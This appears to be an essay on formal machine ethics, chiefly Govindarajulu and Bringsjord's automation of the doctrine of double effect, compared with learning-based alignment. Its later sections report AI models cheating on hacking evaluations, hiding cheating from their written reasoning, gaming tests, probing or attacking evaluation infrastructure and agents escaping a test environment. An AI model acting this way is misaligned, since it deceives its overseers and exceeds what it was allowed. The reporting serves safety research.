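Two printed formulas do not match their explanations. One of them, F1, has an extra negation sign in front of O in the paper. Because ¬O(¬α) means that α is permitted, an action would pass the printed test only if nobody could prove it permitted. The table drops the extra sign. Keeping the sign and changing "not provable" to "provable" would also correct the formula. The machine would then have to prove that an action is permitted, which would be safer and closer to the 2006 rule.

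The other mismatch is in the definition of a means, ▷. To test whether a harm is the means to a good, the machine should delete every formula that mentions anyone or anything involved in the harm, then check whether the good still occurs. The paper defines ⊗(Γ, θ) as the formulas in Γ that do *not* mention anything in θ, so ⊗ already deletes the right formulas. But the printed test uses Γ − ⊗(Γ, θ), which keeps only the formulas that should be deleted. The intended test is whether ⊗(Γ, θ) ⊢ ¬Holds(g, t₂), meaning that the good effect does not occur without those people and things.

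### Switching and pushing

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord applied the conditions to two trolley problems. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for two people, P1 and P2, who can't move in time. In the switching case, the agent can divert the trolley to a side track, where it will kill P3. In the pushing case, the agent can push P3 in front of the trolley, which will stop it but kill P3.

A dead person has a utility of −1 at each moment, everything else has a utility of 0, and the threshold is 0.5. Switching fails F2 if the condition is applied literally, because it starts one death and ends none (P1 and P2 are still alive), so the sum is negative. The sum has to compare the action with doing nothing. The paper reports simulations both with and without the action, so it presumably makes this comparison. F3a needs a similar adjustment, because the only good effects here are deaths that the action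 prevents.

The trolley moves one position per moment. P1 and P2 stand at positions 4 and 5. The switch sends the trolley from position 3 to the start of the side track, where P3 stands at position 3, while in the pushing case P3 lands at position 3 on the main track. If each death counts from the moment of impact and the horizon H is, say, 10, the sums are:

| | Do nothing | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
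| Time of each death | P1 at 4, P2 at 5 | P3 at 6 | P3 at 3 |
| Total utility | −13 | −5 | −8 |
| Gain over doing nothing | – | 8 | 5 |

Both actions easily pass the threshold. But if the horizon H were 5, pushing would have no benefit, and switching would seem to do no harm because P3 would still be alive.

Both actions also satisfy the conditions on prohibition and intention. The agent has an explicit duty to save P1 and P2, and a DCEC rule turns a duty the agent knows about into an intention. The premises don't imply an intention to kill P3.

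Only F4 separates the two cases. If the machine deletes P3 from the switching case, the trolley still takes the side track and P1 and P2 survive, so P3's death is a side effect. If it deletes P3 from the pushing case, nothing stops the trolley and they die, so pushing fails. The reported run times, in seconds, were:

| | Formulas | Simulation, no action | Simulation with action | F4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
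| Switching | 39 | 0.591 | 1.116 | 0.49 |
| Pushing | 38 | 0.602 | 0.801 | 0.055 |

F1, F3a and F3b took another 0.57 seconds for both cases together.

These results show that a prover can reach the doctrine's verdicts within a few seconds when people supply the right premises. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord supplied the utilities, the duty to save P1 and P2, and a complete model of the tracks and the trolley's motion. They would have preferred the agent to derive the duty from more basic principles, but they note that experimenters also tell human participants to save P1 and P2. The two cases come from a set of 19 that the psychologist Marc Hauser and colleagues used with people.

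Strictly speaking, the agent also does not prove that its own action is permissible. The DCEC can express the separate conditions, but not the overall verdict. The system as a whole can therefore establish that an action complies even though the agent, as represented in the logic, does not know it.

### Is double effect a sound principle?

The means test removes everything about a person when it should remove only the harm to that person. Suppose a robot calls a surgeon to operate on a contagious patient, and the surgeon saves the patient but catches the infection. If the machine deletes every formula that mentions the surgeon, nobody operates and the patient dies. The test therefore counts the surgeon's infection as a means of saving the patient, though it is a side effect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the definition "far from perfect" and mention a related difficulty with effects that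 involve the same objects.

The doctrine also has awkward cases. In one variant, the side track loops back to the main track, so the trolley stops only because it hits the person on the side track. Many people accept switching in this case even though it uses the harm as a means. The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect to allow such actions as long as the agent does not intend the harm. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that their formalization covers triple effect too. But if a machine drops F4 and keeps the other conditions, pushing P3 also becomes permissible, because F4 was the only condition that pushing failed. A better version would need a richer account of intention, in which someone who pushes P3 at least intends the trolley to hit P3.

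Self-sacrifice is another problem, because double effect forbids a soldier from throwing himself on a grenade and using the harm to his own body to save others. Govindarajulu and colleagues wrote an amended doctrine, DDE\*, that allows harm as a means if the agent knows that the harm affects only itself. This is a sensible repair, but it requires a logic in which an agent can have beliefs about itself *as* itself. The 2019 paper describes its proof method for a simplified logic that lacks this feature.

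### Acting on uncertain beliefs

The trolley simulations involve no uncertainty about what will happen, and the 2017 formalization cannot handle any. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord began to address this in *Strength Factors* (2017), which assigns beliefs levels of strength instead of probabilities. In a later version, whatever an agent perceives becomes a belief at level 4 on a scale that goes up to 6, and a conclusion is as strong as its weakest premise.

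The weakest-premise rule is simple but risky. If ten independent premises each have an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 11%, yet the rule would grade the conclusion as highly as each premise. The levels are not meant to be probabilities, and Giancola (2023) argues in *Reasoning with cognitive likelihood for artificially-intelligent agents* that people do not calculate probabilities when they judge that another driver will probably run a red light. But a machine that makes life-and-death decisions still needs to avoid long chains of steps that are only likely.

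Giancola, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Carlos Varela applied this approach to US Airways Flight 1549 in papers that the RAIR Lab dates to 2020 and 2022. The plane lost thrust in both engines after hitting birds in January 2009, and its captain landed it on the Hudson River. Their artificial agent looks for the plan most likely to fulfil an obligation, given beliefs that may contradict each other. It uses ShadowAdjudicator, a program that weighs competing arguments and, according to the slides *Reasoning with Inconsistency*, calls ShadowProver for the purely logical parts. In the case study, the agent selects the river as a landing site. Because its designers already knew this was the right answer, the case shows that the method can represent the captain's decision but leaves open whether it would have found that decision in the few minutes available.

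Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, combine uncertainty with double effect. A military squad wants to know whether it may destroy a former hospital that terrorists might be using. An "adjudicator" program receives conflicting reports and has to decide whether the benefit condition holds:

| Report | What it implies about the benefit condition | Adjudicator's belief that the condition fails |
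|---|---|---|
| A high-altitude drone detects nobody inside. | It fails. | Level 3 |
| A faulty low-altitude drone reports that someone is both inside and not inside. | No verdict | Level 2 |
| Radar detects two people who seem to be assembling a weapon. | It holds. | Level 1 |
| The repaired drone identifies them as civilians with a car engine. | It fails. | Level 3 |

This example uses a four-level scale. Level 3 means that the claim is more reasonable to believe than its opposite, so the adjudicator does not approve the attack. Each step took between 2.87 and 3.82 seconds.

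The verdict is right, but partly by luck. The adjudicator compares how many agents hold each belief, and one of the two votes against the attack comes from the high-altitude drone, which wrongly found the building empty. Without that vote, the count would be tied. Bringsjord and colleagues say that their adjudicator weighs the arguments behind the reports, which would be much better, but the levels in this example depend on the count.

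Only the benefit condition is uncertain here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses how hard it is to apply constraints on an agent's actions when outcomes are uncertain. For double effect, somebody would have to decide, for example, whether a robot may act if there is a 10% chance that the harm will be the means to the benefit.

### Locking a gun

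The simulations in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* apply the same tools to a person's action. In one, an AI that can lock an attacker's gun proves that firing it is forbidden because the shot would end an innocent person's ability to pursue any goals. The AI then looks for a proof that double effect overrides the prohibition, finds none, and locks the gun. In the other, an officer's shot would kill the attacker and save four members of law enforcement. The AI proves that double effect allows the shot and leaves the officer's gun unlocked. The proofs took less than a second in the first simulation and 3 seconds in the second on an Apple laptop.

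The formal rule is much broader than its explanation. It forbids knowingly preventing another person from achieving a goal, unless double effect overrides it. Taken literally, it could forbid winning a chess game against someone who wants to win. The rule may also be too narrow, because "prevent" requires the attacker to know what the victim wants and intends to do. Someone who fires into a crowd of strangers may know little about either.

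The simulations also give the AI the facts that are hardest to establish, including who is innocent, what the attacker intends and that this isn't self-defence. Locking the gun when the AI finds no proof is a cautious default against attackers, but it could leave a victim with a gun that doesn't fire. The authors also consider that manufacturers might leave the AI out, and reply that AI elsewhere in a "sensor-rich" city could detect the weapons and stop the attackers on the way. That might work, but it would give machines the power to watch and obstruct people across the city.

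### Who chooses the code?

In the trolley cases, the verdict a machine can prove depends on its ethical theory. A utilitarian machine could prove that it ought to push P3, while a machine that follows the doctrine of double effect could prove that it ought not to. Bringsjord and colleagues still let people choose the theory, provided that somebody can formalize it.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also argue that double effect "in a sense rises above philosophical debates" between theories. They cite experiments in which people's judgments followed it regardless of their ethical backgrounds, and note its role in many legal systems. This is good reason to think people would find such a machine's decisions familiar, but weaker evidence that the decisions are right, because people can share a mistaken intuition.

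Other researchers let a machine use several moral theories. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) built HERA, a software library that can assess a situation using utilitarianism, double effect and a principle inspired by Pareto efficiency. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, designed an algorithm that plans under several moral theories at once and judges a choice partly by how it would look in retrospect. Their test case is whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. Using several theories seems more suitable where people disagree about ethics, but somebody still has to choose which ones to include.

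### Cases that nobody foresaw

Even when people agree on an ethical code, it may not determine what a machine should do. The RAIR Lab gives the example of a robot that ought to help all injured soldiers but has only one health pack for two of them. It should help one of them rather than neither. The doctrine of double effect permits helping either soldier, but doesn't specify which. The 2019 paper therefore lists finding the most ethical action as a separate task for a reasoner, beyond proving that a given action is ethical.

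A missing fact is harder to deal with than a tie. In 2021, Bringsjord and colleagues raised the objection that people have to write their AI's knowledge by hand. They planned to connect the AI to existing stores of general knowledge, and they suggested that automated reasoning could generate new knowledge from what a machine perceives. *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* (2025) still calls combining sophisticated ethical theories with adaptive learning in one system an open challenge.

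Wrongly described facts also cause trouble, as in the smart home that left its lights off. That example came from a working implementation of double effect. Dennis (2024) explains in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that the program's model lists the possible actions, their consequences and the mechanisms that connect them.

### The cost of proof

The DCEC inherits undecidability from first-order logic, and this affects F1 and F3b. An action passes them only if no proof exists that it is forbidden or that the agent intends harm, and a search that runs out of time cannot establish that no such proof exists.

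Govindarajulu and Bringsjord are "cautiously optimistic" about this. They propose a library of common proof patterns to speed up the search, and point out that software verification routinely overcomes the same problem. That is a fair answer for small, well-understood problems. But the trolley cases used about 40 formulas, while the 2006 estimate for a working robot went up to four million. Neither the 2017 nor the 2021 paper measures how run times grow. A robot would also have to judge whole plans, a problem whose computational complexity Lindner, Mattmueller and Nebel (2019) studied.

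Engineers could make the problem decidable by fixing a finite list of people, objects and moments, and by limiting how many beliefs about beliefs the machine considers. The trolley cases would fit within these limits, and many hospital jobs might too. Bringsjord and colleagues prefer to keep the more expressive logic, and they require an ethical reasoner to be able to work on undecidable problems.

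## Can the approach govern systems that learn, and do they need it?

In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote that their double-effect test could be added as a layer on top of an existing system of any design, including a deep neural network. The layer would inspect the system much as a verification program inspects other software. This works only if the system meets the gray-box requirement by revealing its intentions and prohibitions.

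### Why the check needs intentions

They explain the requirement with two self-driving cars. The cars have the same utility function and available actions, and each has to hit either a human or a dog. Both hit the dog. But the second car has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can, so only the first complies with double effect. An observer who knew only the utilities and actions could not tell the cars apart.

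The example is slightly odd, because a car that likes killing dogs would presumably assign a high utility to dead dogs. It works if "utility" means the designers' ethical score for each outcome rather than the car's own goals. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's other argument is better. Winning a million dollars has a high utility for most people, but few intend to do it, because they think they can't. So an intention depends at least on utility and the perceived chance of success, though they don't say how the two combine. Intentions matter for safety as well as blame, since the second car may swerve towards a dog on an otherwise empty road.

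The check can be applied, at least in theory, to a white box, whose beliefs and intentions are all open to view. A black box shows only the information it takes in and the actions it produces, so there are no visible beliefs or intentions to check. People could ask it to state its intentions, but they would then be relying on its honesty.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord sketch how the check would apply to two kinds of system between these extremes. The easy one is a classical planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. Its intention is known because people give it the goal explicitly. A harm counts as a means if it is a precondition of one action and the good is an effect of a later action. Taken literally, this misses the obvious case of a robot that kills a patient for organs, because the death is a precondition of the transplant and the cure is an effect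 of the same transplant, not of a later action. Changing "later" to "the same or a later" would fix that.

The harder case is an agent that sees only part of its situation and maximizes a numerical reward. For this agent, they had to propose changes to the system itself. Engineers would split each state into separate variables, to distinguish good effects from bad ones, and would add explicit goal states. Much of the training of language models also uses rewards, and nobody writes their goals into them as formulas.

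### Do current models reveal what they intend?

A language model's developer can read all of the model's billions of numbers but cannot simply look up an intention among them. To find one, the developer has to ask the model, read the reasoning it writes while it works, or try to interpret its internal activity.

Asking a model whether it followed the rules works poorly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models hacking exercises with rules about which systems they could attack. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tried to cheat some of the time, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the machine it was running on. The models did not consistently admit this when AISI asked them, and they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI allows that some of them may have misunderstood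 the rules, in which case their reports would be honest but still useless to a checker.

Written reasoning was not reliable either, because the models often cheated without mentioning it there. Claude Opus 4.7, which controls how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote any for the action that AISI classed as cheating. In other cases, a model's reasoning addressed whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took the action. A gray-box check could catch those cases.

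Training can make the problem worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the signs track actual cheating, silent cheating became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at roughly the same rate. Google takes this as evidence that penalizing the reasoning directly caused the model to mention its shortcuts less often in the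 first run.

This complicates the gray-box requirement, because a system punished for revealing forbidden intentions may learn to stop revealing them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's layer evaluates a system without retraining it, so it would not create this pressure by itself, but developers would if they used its refusals as training data.

Internal activity looks more promising. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and had four teams look for it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the goal, but the team that could only talk to the model did not. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity. It caught 95–99% of deceptive responses when set to raise a false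 alarm on 1% of ordinary conversations, but they still judged it too weak to be a robust defence. The double-effect conditions also require establishing what a model intends, and detecting deception falls well short of that.

The full double-effect check therefore cannot run reliably on today's language models, but a narrower check can. The 2006 rule requires only a proof that an action is permissible and has no condition about intentions. A hospital could use it to decide whether a robot may open a drug cabinet, even without knowing the robot's intention. However, this check would not distinguish between the two cars.

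### What he has written about learning

Govindarajulu's 2018 suspicion that deep learning produces untrustworthy agents makes him look like an opponent of machine learning. So does another chapter from that year, in which he, Bringsjord and two co-authors argued that what engineers call machine learning is not real learning. By their standard, which comes from mathematics teaching, somebody who has really learned a function understands its definition, can work out its values and can prove the answers correct. A network trained on examples to approximate the function does not meet that standard.

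This now looks wrong as a claim about what trained systems can do, because language models write proofs that pass computer checkers. The authors could still maintain that the training process is not real learning. But that would matter little for safety because, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord themselves argued against Searle, a machine can do harm without the inner state that a philosopher demands of it.

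His other work is more favorable to learning. *Demystifying "Value Alignment"* (2018), which he co-wrote, formally links value alignment to ethical principles, according to its subtitle, in a logic from the same family as the DCEC. In *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018) described a machine that would learn virtues by watching good people. They had set out an earlier version in May 2018 in *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning*.

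In virtue ethics, the best action is the one a virtuous person would perform. Govindarajulu and his co-authors use a version by the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, in which people learn what "honest" means by pointing to honest people, much as they learn what "water" means without knowing any chemistry. They pick out these exemplars through admiration, so a machine would need a formal account of admiration, a way to represent traits, and a method for learning a trait from a few observations.

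The method relies on generalization. Under its definition, a set of formulas Φ generalizes the observations Ψ if every observation in Ψ can be proved from Φ. Suppose a machine admires a shopkeeper who tells one customer that a bicycle is new and another that a lamp is broken. The machine can derive both observations from the rule "describe goods truthfully" and the facts about the bicycle and the lamp.

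It can also derive them from "describe goods truthfully when the customer could find out anyway". The definition does not favour the better rule, so a machine that learns in logic can learn a bad rule from a few good examples, just as a neural network can. Its one advantage is that people could read the rule it had learned and correct it.

Govindarajulu and colleagues call the work embryonic and say they do not advocate virtue ethics over other theories. They suggest that virtuous robots might be easier to understand and work with if virtues are stable and help predict behaviour. The paper shows that he objects more to learning whose results nobody can inspect than to learning itself.

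### The case for learning what people want

Very little published criticism is aimed at Govindarajulu by name. The clearest examples are the replies by Dennis and Nallur in the position paper they wrote with him and Bringsjord. Most objections relevant to his approach are general ones about fixed rules or constraints on machines.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the best-known case for learning. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he proposes that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do. He does not want to give machines one correct morality. According to Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he regards the attempt to impart "values" and "ethics" to AI as a dangerous folly.

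The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to let people stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues worked this out in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Let U be the value to a person of an action the machine is considering. The machine can act at once, which is worth E[U] on average. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can wait and let the person decide. If the person allows the action exactly when U is positive, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than either alternative.

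Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that U is 10 and a 40% chance that it is −10. Acting is worth 2 on average, and waiting is worth 6 if the person always decides correctly. If the robot were certain that U was 10, waiting would gain nothing. If the person decides wrongly a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot does better by acting when it expects the person to be wrong more than 40% of the time.

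A machine under the 2006 rule also defers to people, but it does so whenever it lacks a proof, even if it assigns a high probability to the action being good. Its rating of human judgement makes no difference, which is a useful safety margin. Russell's machine has the advantage when the code itself is wrong, because the 2006 rule gives a machine no reason to defer once it has a proof from that code.

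Russell also objects to prohibitions more directly, with what he calls the loophole principle. If a sufficiently intelligent machine has an incentive to bring something about, people will generally fail to write rules that stop it from doing that or something equivalent.

An experiment at the security firm Dreadnode illustrates the point. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed the prohibited behaviour and threatened automatic failure. But four models cheated more under instructions meant to prevent it, and cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's own infrastructure. The models could ignore these instructions, whereas an ethical layer would enforce them. But a layer that blocked only web searches would still have let the models probe the infrastructure.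 Forbidding everything that lacks a proof of permissibility is a better answer to Russell than any list of prohibitions.

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky raise a different problem in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its moves. If they could have, it would have played no better than they did. The designers of a general AI similarly cannot check its behaviour in every situation, so they will have to verify what it is trying to do. This on balance supports the gray-box requirement. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also worry about permanence, which is harder to answer. They ask what would have happened if Archimedes had built a lasting machine with the fixed moral code of ancient Greece, which accepted slavery. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord want an ethical layer that thieves cannot remove, and such a layer might also be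 hard for later generations to correct.

In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox call for systems with human-friendly values that they provably keep even as they improve themselves. They reject proposals to make AI safe by constraining its behaviour. Like Govindarajulu, they want proof, but about the machine's goals instead of its actions. Nobody has produced such a proof for a language model, and doing so is much harder than checking an action against a rule.

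Learning values from behaviour also has limits. In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argued that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards people seem to be pursuing from what they do, handles norms badly because norms involve time and counterfactuals. Whether someone should hand over a book may depend on whether they borrowed it last month, and a reward based only on the present situation leaves that out. A nurse who never steals medicine may be obeying a rule or may never have wanted any, and the observed behaviour is the same either way. People also often do what they ought not to do, so a perfect imitation of them would include their faults. Arnold and colleagues recommended combining learning with explicit norms. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite the paper for the difficulty of learning a utility function and for doubt that existing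 methods could learn a principle as intricate as double effect.

### Written principles without proofs

Language models have weakened that doubt considerably. They can explain the doctrine of double effect and apply it to cases that nobody has formalized. Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than that of *The Ethicist*, an advice column in the *New York Times*. These ratings measure how good the advice seems to readers, but no hand-written code could be included in such a comparison.

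Laboratories now also train models on explicit principles. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022), a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers using written principles, and further training rewards the answers that another model judges to follow them better. OpenAI's deliberative alignment (Guan and colleagues, 2024) teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. In both methods, people choose a code in plain language, as in the first of the Four Steps, but nobody translates the code into logic, and no prover checks the result.

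Training a model on principles can work well. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 on principles against covert action, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. They warned that the rate may have fallen partly because the model recognized that it was being tested.

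Results at the end of 2026 vary enormously between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. The remaining figures here come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
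| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The best result shows that training can make cheating rare, but the spread among Google's models shows that it does not always do so. AISI also found no clear trend in cheating as capability increased, and concluded that training methods matter a lot. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, traces the problem to the measures that training rewards. For example, training may reward passing a set of tests as a proxy for writing code that works, so a model that passes without working code still gets the reward.

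At a rate of 0.8%, an agent that did a thousand such tasks a day would cheat about eight times. That may be acceptable when the agent drafts spreadsheets, where somebody can correct the result, but not when it gives drugs to patients. The case for an enforced layer is therefore strongest where mistakes are irreversible and the rules are clear enough to write down.

### Joining a language model to a checker

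Some recent systems combine the two approaches. In *AgentSpec* (2025), Wang, Poskitt and Sun let people write rules for an agent run by a language model. Each rule has a triggering event, conditions to check and a response, such as stopping the action or asking the user. The checks take milliseconds. The rules prevented unsafe actions in more than 90% of cases with agents that write code, and eliminated all hazardous actions in simulated household tasks.

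The researchers also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write the rules, which addresses the old complaint that somebody has to write all the formulas by hand. For the household robots, about 96% of what o1's rules flagged was dangerous, but they caught only about 71% of the dangers. AgentSpec also does much less than Govindarajulu proposed, because it matches actions against conditions and does not prove anything about obligations, beliefs or intentions.

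ShieldAgent, by Chen, Kang and Li (2025), makes more use of logic. It uses language models to extract rules from policy documents, then combines these rules with probabilistic reasoning to judge an agent's actions. It detected 90.1% of violations in the paper's own tests. The weak point in both systems is the translation between ordinary language and formal rules, and a prover would not help with that.

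Enforcement below the model has already mattered in practice. A configuration mistake made one of AISI's hacking exercises impossible to solve. The model kept working on it, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. It failed because engineers had built that infrastructure securely, which did not require knowing what the model intended. But containment failed at OpenAI in July 2026, when, InternetUA reports, a group of its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.
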